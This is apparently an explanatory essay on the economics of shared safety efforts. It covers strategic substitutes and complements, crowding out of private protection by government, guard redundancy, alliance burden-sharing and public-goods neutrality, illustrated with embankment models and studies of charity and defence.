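Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, cite the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. By their account, the bag containing the bomb started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either transfer. The case shows how danger can pass from one airline to another, but not that any airline cut its screening because others were careless.

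The encouragement in these models is often weaker than the discouragement under summed effort, where a firm cuts a full unit for each unit its neighbour adds. With two valves, the firm adds about 0.58 for each unit the neighbour adds when the neighbour's effort is 1, but only 0.05 when it is 3. By then the neighbour's valve already holds 95% of the time, so improving it further hardly increases how often the firm's own valve matters. For airlines the effect is smaller still at realistic probabilities. If each airline had a one-in-a-million chance of passing on a bomb, one airline's screening would change the value of the other's by a millionth.

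Even when each party rarely fails, a failure somewhere becomes likely if there are enough parties. If a hundred neighbours each had a valve that failed 5% of the time, all the valves would hold at once only 0.6% of the time, and work on one more valve would be nearly pointless. Kunreuther and Heal find something similar in computer networks, where a virus that enters one machine can damage all the rest. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the incentive to protect one's own approaches zero. The effect is more limited among airlines because a bomb destroys only one plane. Even with many airlines, unscreened transfers can remove at most 63% of the value of an airline's own screening.

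### When every safeguard must fail, and when one failure is enough

These examples follow a rule that does not need the exponential curve. Let f be the probability that the first party's safeguard fails and g the probability that the second's does. Each falls with its owner's effort, so the slopes f' and g' are negative. If the safeguards fail independently, the cross effect p_xy, which decides between substitutes and complements, is as follows:

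disaster needs both to fail: p = f · g, so p_xy = f' · g', which is positive

disaster needs only one to fail: p = f + g - f · g, so p_xy = -f' · g', which is negative

Efforts are substitutes when every safeguard must fail before the disaster happens, because my safeguard then matters only if yours fails. If any single failure is enough, my safeguard matters only when yours holds, so efforts are complements. Efforts are also substitutes in best-shot problems, where the highest effort sets everyone's protection, and complements in weakest-link problems, where the lowest effort does. In both of these, the parties' safeguards face the same shock, such as one flood that tests two walls, so the responses are less gradual. In a best-shot problem, a party drops its effort to zero once the other does enough, while in a weakest-link problem it matches the other's effort exactly, up to the level it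 would choose for itself.

*Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (2014) makes the same distinction for teams. Agents are complementary if a project succeeds only when all of them succeed, and substitutive if one success is enough. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (2010) also finds complements in a model of a computer cluster whose members invest in security over time. A host stays safe only if it avoids both its own failures and those of others, so the probabilities of being safe multiply.

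Lawyers call this the distinction between alternative care and joint care. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, gives an example with two factories on a lake. A filter costs each factory 6, contamination causes 10 in harm, and the factories that cause the harm split the liability equally. If the lake is contaminated only when both factories discharge into it, one filter prevents all the harm and a second adds nothing. A factory whose neighbour has no filter would spend 6 on one to avoid 5 in liability. Neither factory therefore installs a filter, even though a single filter would prevent 10 in harm at a cost of 6.

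If one factory's discharge is enough to contaminate the lake, care is joint. Installing a filter saves a factory 5 when its neighbour has none, but 10 when its neighbour has one, because the factory would otherwise pay for all the harm. Both may therefore install filters and spend a total of 12 to prevent a harm of 10. Complementary efforts can produce too much safety as well as too little when the law makes the only careless party pay for all the harm.

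### Vaccination and baggage screening

Some measures against contagion stop only trouble from one's own source, while others also stop trouble passed on by neighbours. Heal and Kunreuther point out that an airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a transferred bag, whereas a person who takes a fully effective vaccine cannot catch the disease from anyone. The table uses the earlier airline figures for both kinds of measure: a 20% chance of trouble from one's own source, a 10% chance that an unprotected neighbour passes trouble on, and a loss of 1,000.

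| What one's own protection saves | Neighbour unprotected | Neighbour protected |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage screening | 180 | 200 |
| Vaccination | 280 | 200 |

An airline's screening is more valuable when other airlines also screen, because one airline's lapse is enough to bring down a plane that another has screened. With vaccination, one neighbour can infect the other only if neither has taken the vaccine, so each person's vaccination makes the other's less valuable. If a vaccination costs 240 in money and discomfort, exactly one of the two people gets it.

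The direction of the response depends on the safety measure, not the industry. Heal and Kunreuther note that the Israeli airline El Al checked transferred bags as well as its own, which put it in the same position as the vaccinated person. Such checks are most useful when other airlines are careless.

*Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* extends the comparison to people and airports with different numbers of connections. The best-connected people get vaccinated and the others free-ride on them, which helps because well-connected people spread the most disease. With airport security, the least connected airports invest. A busy hub faces so much risk from other airports that its own screening protects it less, yet a lapse there spreads furthest. The paper groups two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, with airport security.

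Attackers who choose their targets can create complements in another way. A visible burglar alarm sends burglars next door, as Heal and Kunreuther note, so it gives the neighbours more reason to buy one too. The houses are connected only through the burglar's choice of target, since one house's failure cannot damage another.

### When more guards mean less security

Inspectors and guards usually back each other up, so each has a reason to relax when another is added. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, asks when this relaxation outweighs the benefit of the extra person. In the model, team members look for an error independently, the system crashes only if they all miss it, and all members receive the same punishment if it does. Cheng proves that each member becomes more likely to miss the error as the team grows, and that the risk of a crash can also rise.

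Cheng states the condition in terms of how steeply the cost of vigilance rises as a member tries to miss fewer errors. In the standard model's units of effort, the condition is that unit cost falls as effort increases, the same bulk discount that allowed a backfire under summed effort. If unit cost is constant, adding people leaves the risk unchanged, as in the standard model. If it rises, adding people makes the system safer.

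Suppose an error is certain to be present, a crash causes each member a loss of 100, and a member who misses a fraction m of errors spends effort equivalent to a loss of 20 · (1 - √m), which has the required discount. One person alone misses 1% of errors. Two equally vigilant people each miss 22%, and both miss the same error 4.6% of the time. Three equally vigilant people each miss 40%, and all three miss the same error 6.3% of the time.

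Equal vigilance is hard to sustain in this example, however. If one of the two slips and misses 25%, the other does best to miss only 16%, and the first then relaxes and misses 39%. Eventually one person does all the watching and the risk returns to 1%. Cheng compares only equilibria in which everyone behaves alike, so the backfire would happen only if something kept the members behaving alike.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. He described three ways this could happen: a new guard may be an insider who helps the attackers, guards may shirk because they expect others to do the job, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Only shirking is a case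 of strategic substitutes among guards. The managers' response is closer to risk compensation.

Sagan's figures for shirking were assumptions. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes his model, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. If the guards act independently, two guards give the best protection, stopping 84% of attacks. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each added guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Five guards then give the best protection, stopping 92% of attacks, and protection never collapses as more are added. If the reduction is 5%, protection soon approaches 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

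Bunn also described an opposite effect. Guards at some American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues beside them, they might fight, which would make their efforts complements. He noted that no public data showed the strength of any of these effects, and suggested measuring them in the mock attacks that plants already staged.

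A collapse to zero goes well beyond what the free-riding model predicts, because guards who shirk only when others already provide protection have a reason to start working again once that protection fails. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms and finds that insiders were the reason security got worse as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and aggravated the damage from insiders. The simulation tests whether the argument is consistent, but it contains no data on real guards.

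Real cases are hard to interpret. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in reviews that failed to catch switches installed upside down. Each may have relied on the others, but they may also have shared the same mistaken drawing or assumption, which would be a common failure rather than free-riding.

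### Mixed cases

Varian remarks that many systems mix these cases, and the direction of the response can then change with the level of effort. Hirshleifer described cases between summed effort and weakest link, in which every contribution counts but smaller ones count for more. In an example with two stretches of embankment of heights x and y, the lower stretch counts fully and the higher one counts half, so the risk is exp(-(min(x,y) + max(x,y)/2)). While the neighbour supplies less than 2.61 units, the firm cuts two units for each one the neighbour adds, and the risk stays at 2%. Between 2.61 and 3.07, the firm matches the neighbour unit for unit, and the risk falls to 1%. Above 3.07, the firm cuts half a unit for each unit the neighbour adds, and the risk stays at 1%.

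With three parties, whether two parties' efforts are substitutes or complements can depend on how reliable the third party's safeguard is. Suppose a disaster happens if at least two of three independent safeguards fail. If the third safeguard is very reliable, a disaster practically requires the first two to fail together, so their owners' efforts are substitutes. If the third is almost certain to fail, one more failure is enough to cause a disaster, and the same two efforts are complements. The efforts switch from substitutes to complements when the third safeguard's probability of failure rises above one half.

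A single firm may also own safeguards of more than one type. If the two drains also had shared pumps that could clear the water when a valve sticks, the plants would flood only if at least one valve failed and the pumps failed too. With each valve failing 10% of the time and the pumps failing 20% of the time, the risk is 3.8%. The first firm could cut that risk by 0.90 percentage points by halving its own valve's failure rate, or by 1.90 points by halving the pumps' failure rate.

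If the neighbour then replaces its valve with one that fails only 1% of the time, the value of the first firm's valve work rises slightly to 0.99 points, while the value of its work on the pumps falls to only 1.09. The neighbour's effort complements the firm's valve work and substitutes for its pump work, so the firm has reason to move money from pumps to valves. If the neighbour had instead halved the failure rate of the pumps, both measures would have lost half their value, and the firm would have had reason to cut back on both.

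## What happens as one party's effort grows very large

A government that wants to protect a whole town might build the shared embankment far higher than either firm would pay for. Each firm then faces a very large effort y that does not depend on its own decisions. Whether a firm still spends anything on safety depends on how much its first unit of effort would be worth.

### The stopping test

A party stops entirely once the value of its first unit is no more than the cost of that unit:

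-p_x(0,y) · L ≤ c'(0)

The zero in p_x(0,y) means the party is making no effort yet. The test assumes that later units of effort are no more worthwhile than the first, so a party that rejects the first unit also rejects the rest.

As y grows, the value of the firm's first unit of effort approaches a limit. If that limit is below the unit's cost, the firm stops making any effort at some finite y. If the limit is above the cost, the firm makes some effort however large y becomes. If the value falls towards the cost without reaching it, the firm's effort shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The table applies this test with a loss of 100.

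| Case | Eventual value of first unit | Cost of first unit | Firm's effort as y grows | Shared risk as y grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed effort, linear cost | 0 | 1 | zero from y = 4.61 | falls towards 0 |
| Summed effort, quadratic cost | 0 | 0 | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |
| Best shot | 0 | 1 | drops to zero at y = 2.88 | falls towards 0 |
| Summed effort plus a private loss of 10 | 10 | 1 | falls towards 2.30 | falls towards 0 |
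| Independent hazards | 100 | 1 | rises towards 4.61 | falls towards 1% |

Economists who study gifts to public goods use a similar test. *Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) defines a contributor's dropout value as the total provision at which that person stops giving. Cornes and Hartley note that earlier work usually assumed everyone has a dropout value, and they describe preferences for which nobody does. For example, a household whose spending on itself levels off below its income gives away the remainder however much others provide.

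The cut-off can also be an income level. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review a standard model in which people with the same tastes divide their incomes between themselves and a public good. People with incomes below a certain level give nothing, and everyone else gives all their income above that level.

### Summed effort

With linear cost, the firm's first unit of effort is worth 100 · exp(-y) and costs 1, so the firm stops investing once the government's effort, y, reaches 4.61. Until then, the firm cuts its own effort by one unit for each unit the government adds, so the government's first 4.61 units do not reduce the risk. Beyond that point, the firm has no effort left to cut, and each unit the government adds has its full effect. The risk is then exp(-y), which is 0.67% at y = 5 and 0.0045% at y = 10.

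*Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, reaches the same conclusion for a government that taxes households and spends the money on a public good. Public spending leaves the total unchanged until it has driven the households' voluntary contributions to zero.

With the quadratic cost x²/2, the first sliver of effort is practically free. Its value, 100 · exp(-y), is tiny when y is large but always positive. The firm therefore never stops entirely. Its rule for how much to buy, 100 · exp(-(x+y)) = x, rearranges to

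x · exp(x) = 100 · exp(-y)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as y grows, so x must too. Once x is small, exp(x) is close to 1 and x is roughly 100 · exp(-y), which falls by 63% with each unit of effort the government adds.

| Government's effort y | Firm's effort x | Risk | Risk if the firm had stayed at 3.39 | Offset on the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.39 | 3.39% | 3.39% | 0.77 |
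| 2 | 1.94 | 1.94% | 0.46% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44% | 0.023% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.0045% | 0.00015% | 0.0045 |

The firm stops adding effort when its effort, x, equals 100 times the risk, so x is also the risk in per cent. At y = 10 the firm contributes very little, perhaps an annual walk along the bank.

A firm may also keep contributing because its first effort is unusually productive. In *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, Cornes and Hartley (2007) analyse public goods in which people's contributions are imperfect substitutes, and the first small contribution from someone who has given nothing adds a great deal for its size. They prove that giving nothing is then never a best response, even at a constant unit cost.

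### Best shot

The first-unit test gives the wrong answer under best shot. If the neighbour's wall is 1 unit high, the firm's first unit adds no protection because it only matches that height. But the firm still gains by building a wall of 4.61 units, because everything above the first unit protects it. The firm has to compare building the full wall with building none, so its effort drops from 4.61 to zero at y = 2.88.

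Once the firm withdraws, it never returns, because a higher neighbouring wall makes relying on it even less risky. The risk jumps when the firm withdraws, then falls as the remaining wall rises. It is back at 1% when y reaches 4.61, and any further height makes both plants safer than they were at the start.

### A private benefit sets a floor

Now suppose the firm's effort also prevents accidents of its own, which no embankment built by others can stop. Its maintenance crew might look after both the embankment and the plant's pipes, for instance. With no effort at all, these accidents would cost the firm a further 10. With linear cost, its bill is

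100 · exp(-(x+y)) + 10 · exp(-x) + x

The next unit saves exp(-x) · (100 · exp(-y) + 10) and costs 1, so

b(y) = ln(100 · exp(-y) + 10)

Without the government's help, the firm buys ln 110 = 4.70 units. As the government's effort y grows, the flood term approaches zero and the firm's effort falls toward ln 10 = 2.30, the amount it would buy to guard against its own accidents alone. The offset falls from 0.91 at y = 0 to 0.50 at y = 2.30 and 0.06 at y = 5. The firm's remaining 2.30 units also protect everyone else, because they cut the flood risk to a tenth of what it would be with only the government's embankment.

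The firm's effort has no floor if its private loss is too small to justify even one unit. If the firm's own accidents cost 0.5 instead of 10, it stops investing when 100 · exp(-y) + 0.5 = 1, at y = 5.30, compared with 4.61 in the standard model.

Research on charity has a close parallel. Donors may care about the cause, and they may also enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call warm glow. Nobody else's gift can supply that enjoyment. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, proved that the offset falls to zero as the number of donors grows without limit, under fairly mild conditions. The most important condition is that the first dollar given always brings some enjoyment, however much the charity already has. In data on 125 international relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992, they found little sign that government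 funding had displaced private donations.

*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) tested the prediction by raising the amount that others gave. Each of 85 students received an endowment and could give some of it to the Red Cross to buy books for a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The only other donor was a foundation, which gave a fixed sum. The experimenters then raised the foundation's gift by $6 and cut the student's endowment by $6, as if a tax had paid for the increase.

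A student who cared only about the books should have cut their own gift by the full $6. Students offset 97% of the increase when the foundation's gift started at $4 and 82% when it started at $28. A decline of that size would occur about 7% of the time if the offset did not fall, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The estimated warm glow was also weak, with less than a twentieth of the weight students put on the books themselves. Most of them were probably still far from the point where warm glow alone would have kept them giving.

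An offset measured at one level of effort is not enough to predict where the other party's effort will end up. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues describe three mixtures of motives that all produce an 80% offset when others give $10, but different offsets when others give more. Similarly, in the embankment models at y = 1.5, the firm with quadratic cost and the firm with a private loss both cut about 0.7 of a unit for each unit the government adds. As the government adds more, the effort of the firm with quadratic cost goes to zero, while the other firm's settles at 2.30.

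### Complements rise to a ceiling

When hazards are independent, more effort by one party encourages more effort by others, but only up to a limit. In the example of the two valves, the firm's best response, ln(100 · (1 - exp(-y))), approaches ln 100 ≈ 4.61 as the neighbour's effort y grows. The neighbour's valve then almost never fails, so the firm chooses about the same effort as it would if it were alone on the river.

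The stopping test also works here, but the firm stops only when y is about 0.01 or less, so it does not stop when y is large.

Under independent hazards, a 1% flood risk would remain even if the neighbour's valve were perfect, because the firm's own valve would still fail 1% of the time. In the summed case, by contrast, unlimited effort by one party removes all the risk.

The same limit applies in the weakest-link case. With three or more stretches of embankment, a firm builds no higher than the lowest of the others, as the 2007 article by Cornes and Hartley shows. If one neighbour builds a stretch of 10 units and another builds 1, the firm also builds 1, and the extra height on the tallest stretch adds no protection.

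### Why the cutback has a limit

A party that starts with effort b(0) can cut back by at most b(0), however much the other party adds. If several other parties cut back, their combined reduction is at most the sum of their initial efforts. When risk depends on total effort, any addition larger than this limit therefore leaves everyone safer than before.

This holds even where smaller additions raise the risk. Suppose the firm gets a bulk discount, so that effort x costs 20 · (1 - exp(-x/2)). Alone, it buys 4.61 units and the risk is 1%. Its best response is now 4.61 - 2y, so it cuts two units for each one the government adds, and the risk rises. At y = 2.30 the firm makes no effort and the risk peaks at 10%. Beyond that point the firm has nothing left to cut, so each unit the government adds lowers the risk. The risk drops below the original 1% only once y exceeds 4.61, so a government that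 stops partway leaves the risk higher than if it had done nothing.

The New Deal, the American government's response to the Depression of the 1930s, is an example of the limit in relief for the poor, where spending by different providers adds up much as units of embankment do. Gruber and Hungerman (2005), in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression*, compared church spending with government relief across states from 1929 to 1939. Hardship could affect both, so they used differences in relief that came from the states' political influence, measured by how long their representatives had served on the House Appropriations Committee.

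By one estimate, the New Deal caused church charitable spending to fall by about 30%, yet each dollar of relief displaced only about three cents of church spending. The displacement per dollar was small because the churches had started with only about a tenth of what the New Deal eventually spent. Even if they had all stopped giving, they would have offset only about ten cents of each relief dollar.

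The estimate covers six denominations with a little over a fifth of American churches, and their recorded charity included foreign missions, which relief at home would hardly replace. It still shows how percentages can mislead, since a response can be a large share of one party's effort but small compared with the other party's effort that caused it.

### How much a large effort loses

The firm can cut back only a limited amount, so free-riding cancels a smaller share of a larger contribution. With quadratic cost, the firm cancels 72% of the government's effort when y = 2, 59% when y = 5 and 34% when y = 10. At y = 100 it would cancel about 3%. The offset on the next unit falls faster than this average because, at high y, the firm has almost nothing left to withdraw.

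The share of the risk reduction lost to the firm's response shrinks even faster. With 2 units of effort from the government, the risk falls from 3.39% to 1.94%. It would have fallen to 0.46% if the firm had not responded, so the response eliminates about half of the possible reduction. The loss is about 12% with 5 units and about 0.1% with 10.

The proportional difference in risk does not disappear, though. At y = 10, the risk is about 29 times what it would have been if the firm had not responded, because the 3.38 units of effort it withdrew would have multiplied the remaining risk by 0.034. This makes no practical difference to a firm with 100 to lose, since its expected loss is less than 0.01 either way. A town with a million to lose, however, would face an expected loss of 45 instead of 1.5. Whether the response still matters at large y therefore depends on how much people outside the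 model stand to lose.

### Diminishing returns

An exponential curve makes a very large effort unusually effective, because each unit removes 63% of the remaining risk. Suppose the risk is 1/(1 + x + y) instead, and effort again costs x²/2. A firm alone then chooses 4 units of effort and accepts a risk of 20%. If the government supplies 10 units, the firm still chooses 0.73, and the risk is 8.5%. Reducing the risk to about 1% takes 100 units from the government. The firm's effort still approaches zero as the government's effort grows, but getting close to that limit may take far more government effort than any budget allows.

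A very large effort also requires a party willing to pay for it. In the exponential model with quadratic cost, a party would choose 10 units for its own protection only if it had about 220,000 at stake, more than 2,000 times what the firm stands to lose. Efforts that large are more likely to come from a government, or from a party required by law to make them, than from another firm on the river.

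Diminishing returns also appear in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models a company that supplies a large language model to several competing firms. For example, a travel agency might use the model for a customer chatbot and suffer when it gives bad legal advice about cancellations. Both the supplier and the firms can make such errors rarer by collecting more safety training data. Tsoy finds that the firms invest less when the supplier invests more, but that combined investment does not fall. The paper covers everyday errors like these, but not catastrophic risks.

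In this model, the supplier's data suit each firm's task less well than the firm's own, so n data points from the supplier are equivalent to (n+1)^ρ from the firm. If ρ is one half, the supplier needs about a million data points to replace a thousand of the firm's. The cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of data, which is slower than exponentially, and part of the firm's cost remains even with a perfectly trained model. A supplier could spend a great deal before its customers had no reason to invest.

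### Risks that one party cannot reach

Some routes to a shared disaster can be blocked only by the party that owns them. Suppose the river could also get in through a culvert under the first firm's land, with probability 0.1 · exp(-x), and the government has no right to work there. However high the embankment is, the firm still faces an expected loss of 10 · exp(-x), so it buys 2.30 units, the same floor as with private accidents. Unlike a private accident, though, a flood through the culvert hits both plants. The chance of one is still 1%, and further spending on the embankment cannot reduce it.

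The two firms together would want 3.00 units of work on the culvert, which would halve the risk to 0.5%. The government might get more safety by paying for some of that work than by adding another metre to a bank that is already high enough.

### Relying on one provider

The limit also assumes that a very large effort is a very reliable one. Suppose instead that the government's protection fails completely with probability q, perhaps because the whole embankment rests on one weak foundation. As y grows, the only risk left is that failure, and the firm's expected loss is 100 · q · exp(-x). Its best response approaches

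ln(100 · q), or zero if q is 1% or less

The firm keeps 2.30 units as a backup if q is 10% and 1.61 units if q is 5%. The flood risk is 1% in both cases. If q is 1% or less, the firm keeps no backup, and the risk equals q. Doubts about the main provider therefore lead others to keep up some effort, much as a private benefit does.

This protection depends on the firm knowing q. If it believes the embankment cannot fail when the true chance is 10%, it drops its backup and faces a 10% risk of flood. Its expected cost is 10, compared with 3.30 if it had known q. A long period without floods could easily encourage this mistake, since an embankment that fails one year in ten will often go several years without failing.

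The firm may also be unable to return to its old effort if the government withdraws. The best responses so far were calculated at a constant unit cost of effort, but after years behind a government embankment, the firm may have dismissed its engineers and sold its equipment. If its skills are intact, it buys 4.61 units at a total cost of 5.61, and the risk returns to 1%. If rebuilding those skills raises the unit cost from 1 to 5, it buys only ln 20 = 3.00 units, which leaves a risk of 5% and a total cost of about 20. The fivefold increase is only an illustration, but any lasting rise in unit cost would leave the firm with less protection than it had before the government arrived.

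A firm that foresaw this could keep a small crew in training. With a 10% chance that the government will leave, it would pay up to about 1.44 to preserve its skills, since losing them would raise its later cost by 14.4. But it would ignore the crew's value to the other firm behind the embankment, so the firms could underinvest in spare capacity for the same reason they underinvest in safety.

There is little evidence on what happens when a large provider retreats. Gruber and Hungerman cite earlier work by Hungerman on cuts to welfare for immigrants in the 1990s, which found that one Christian denomination raised its spending by 20 to 38 cents for each dollar the government withdrew. This response was substantial, but it replaced less than half of the lost funding. Gruber and Hungerman caution that the finding concerns one denomination and a very particular change in policy. It also doesn't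 show why the denomination replaced only part of the money, which could reflect limited funds as easily as lost skills.

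## Who ends up paying: unequal parties, large groups and first movers

When two identical firms share an embankment at a constant unit cost, any split of the 4.61 units is an equilibrium. If one firm has more to lose than the other, the only equilibrium is for that firm to build the whole embankment and the other to build nothing.

Suppose a flood would cost the first firm 100 and the second firm 50. The first wants a total of ln 100 = 4.61 units, and the second wants ln 50 = 3.91. The first firm buys more whenever the total is below 4.61, and the second cuts back whenever it is above 3.91, so in the only equilibrium the first buys all 4.61 units and the second buys none. The first firm's total cost is then 5.61, the same as if it were alone on the river. The second firm's total cost is 0.50, compared with 4.91 if it were alone.

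The same happens if the losses are 100 and 99, but much more slowly. Starting from an even split, the second firm would cut 0.01 units each round, the first would make up the difference, and the second would reach zero after about 230 rounds. A real firm would hardly notice differences that small, so the prediction is weak for nearly equal parties.

Who pays depends on costs as well as losses. Varian shows that under summed effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another party could do it for less. If the second firm could build for 0.8 per unit, its ratio would be 50/0.8 = 62.5, still below the first firm's 100, so the first firm would spend 4.61 on work that the second could have done for 3.68.

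The result is less extreme when unit costs rise. With the quadratic cost x²/2, the firms that stand to lose 100 and 50 supply 2.47 and 1.23 units, and the risk is 2.47%. Effort is now proportional to each firm's potential loss, but spending is not, because each extra unit costs more than the last. The larger firm has two-thirds of the losses at stake but pays four-fifths of the safety costs. If the firms minimised their combined costs, each would supply 2.13 units, so the larger firm supplies more than is jointly optimal and the smaller firm much less.

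### Large allies and small ones

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, used this reasoning to explain why the larger members of NATO tended to spend larger shares of their income on defence. The pattern was puzzling because the European members were closer to the front line and less able to defend themselves alone. Some observers credited American moral superiority, but Olson and Zeckhauser first asked whether national self-interest could produce the same result.

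Their example has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for a unit of defence. If the amount a country has already spent does not affect how much more defence it wants, Big Atlantis provides all the defence and Little Atlantis none, as in the case of the two firms with linear cost.

A less extreme version of the argument allows for the strain defence puts on a budget. Suppose the two countries have the same tastes and income per head, but Big Atlantis has twice the population and provides twice as much defence, a proportional share. Both countries enjoy the same total protection, so one more unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, but it costs both countries the same. Big Atlantis will therefore want to provide more, or Little Atlantis less, and their shares will no longer be proportional.

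Olson used the phrase "the exploitation of the great by the small" for cases where the party with more at stake contributes a disproportionate share of the effort. This depends on the parties' efforts adding up to the total level of safety. In the weakest-link case, where safety depends on the lowest effort, neither party does more than the other.

Under best shot, the burden can fall on the smaller party. Suppose the firms losing 100 and 50 each consider building a wall around the whole site, and only the higher wall counts. If the second firm has built its wall to 3.91 units, the first expects to lose 2.00 by relying on it, while building its own higher wall would cost 5.61 in total. The first firm therefore builds nothing, and the second has no reason to stop. This is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which the first firm builds 4.61 units and the second builds nothing. Varian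 names only the party with the highest ratio as the contributor under best shot, which overlooks the equilibrium where the smaller party contributes. In *Top guns may not fire*, Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013) found the same kind of equilibrium in contests between groups. Each group's strength is that of its strongest effort, and the member with the most at stake may contribute nothing.

### When giving depends on wealth

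In the standard model, a firm's wealth has no effect on how much safety it buys. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analysed parties that divide their wealth between a public good and their own consumption, so that each dollar given means a dollar less for themselves. Let w be a party's wealth and G the total that others give. Let f(m) be the amount of the public good the party would choose if it had m to spend altogether. Its best response is

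contribution = max(0, f(w+G) - G)

Other people's contributions work like extra income for a party, which is why G appears inside f. But others have already spent that income on the public good, so the party subtracts G to find how much it still needs to add. If there is more of the public good than the party wants, it cannot sell the excess, so its contribution never falls below zero.

Suppose a party has wealth of 100 and wants to devote 20% of combined resources, meaning its own wealth plus what others give, to the public good. If nobody else gives anything, it gives 20. If others give 10, it wants a total of 22 and adds 12. If others give 25, it wants a total of 25 (20% of 125), so it gives nothing. The amount from others at which a party stops giving is its dropout value, which here is 25. Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, show how to work out who will contribute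 by ranking parties by their dropout values.

The offset is 0.8 here because the party keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar of resources for itself. In general, the offset is 1 minus the share of an extra dollar that the party would spend on the public good. It would be zero for a party that spent every extra dollar on the public good, and Olson and Zeckhauser thought countries come close to this in all-out war. They note that Britain maintained or even increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944, while growing American mobilisation added to allied strength. Britain had other reasons to keep fighting, so the case is consistent with their claim but doesn't prove it.

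### Moving money between contributors

Suppose two parties, A and B, each want to spend 20% of combined resources on the public good. If each has wealth of 100, each gives 11.1. The total is 22.2, although they would want 40 if they decided jointly. The table shows what happens when a government transfers wealth from A to B.

| Wealth of A | Wealth of B | A gives | B gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
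| 100 | 100 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| 95 | 105 | 6.1 | 16.1 | 22.2 |
| 80 | 120 | 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

A transfer of 5 from A to B does not change the total, because A gives 5 less and B gives 5 more. Each still has 88.9 to spend on itself. Economists call this neutrality. According to Faias and colleagues, Peter Warr established it in 1983 and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised it.

A has lost 5, but B's gifts have risen by 5, so A's combined resources w + G are unchanged. The formula therefore gives the same desired total, which A reaches by cutting its own gift by 5. The same holds for B in reverse, so neither has a reason to choose a different gift.

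Contributors with the same tastes all give away everything they have above the same cut-off, so a richer contributor ends up no better off than a poorer one.

Neutrality fails when a transfer takes more from a party than it was contributing. If A loses 20 to B but was contributing only 11.1, A stops contributing and also has to cut its own consumption. B's larger contribution raises the total to 24. In this example, equal wealth produces less of the public good than unequal wealth.

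Transfers to a contributor from people who give nothing also change the total, and can benefit the people who make them. Suppose one party has wealth of 100 and gives 20, while ten others have 75 each and give nothing. If each of the ten hands over 1, the contributor has 110 and gives 22. Each of the ten values an extra unit of the public good at about 0.9, so each pays 1 and gets two extra units worth about 1.8. None of the ten would gain by handing over 1 alone, so such transfers require collective action, as Faias and colleagues point out. They credit the general result to Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler.

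Neutrality also requires that every contributor pay the same for a unit of protection. This condition is hard to meet in safety, where one firm may have better engineers or easier ground to build on. If a transfer moves money to the party that gets more protection for each dollar, total protection may change. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality can fail even among identical countries if they take into account how their contributions change the prices of other goods. Barbieri and Malueg find that when parties do not know each other's circumstances, an increase in one party's contribution can reduce the others' contributions by a smaller, equal or larger amount.

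### Large groups

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, proved that as a group grows, the fraction of its members who contribute falls towards zero. Under the 20% rule, a contributor keeps four dollars for itself for every dollar of the public good, so anyone whose wealth is less than four times the total gives nothing. A larger group provides a slightly larger total, which raises this cut-off, so a smaller fraction of members contributes. The table assumes that members' wealth is evenly spaced up to a maximum of 100.

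| Members | Total given | Wealth needed to contribute | Contributors | Share contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 84.4 | 2 | 20% |
| 100 | 23.4 | 93.7 | 7 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 24.5 | 97.8 | 22 | 2.2% |

The total can never exceed 25 in this example, because at that point even a member with wealth of 100 would give nothing. Increasing the group from ten members to 1,000 therefore adds only 3.4 to the total, and the richest few pay for all of it.

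Andreoni presented the result as a reason to doubt the model, which predicts that only the very rich give, when in fact charities depend on gifts from a great many people. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, report that most American households give each year and that average giving is nearly 2% of income. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) similarly concludes that it is untenable to assume people value their own gifts only for what they add to the total.

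The usual fix is to assume that people get a "warm glow" from giving itself. *Andreoni-Mcguire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving* finds that Ribar and Wilhelm's result, that the offset falls to zero as the group grows, holds if a non-negligible fraction of members would never stop giving, however much others supplied. If every member would stop once others supplied enough, the others eventually offset a contribution in full.

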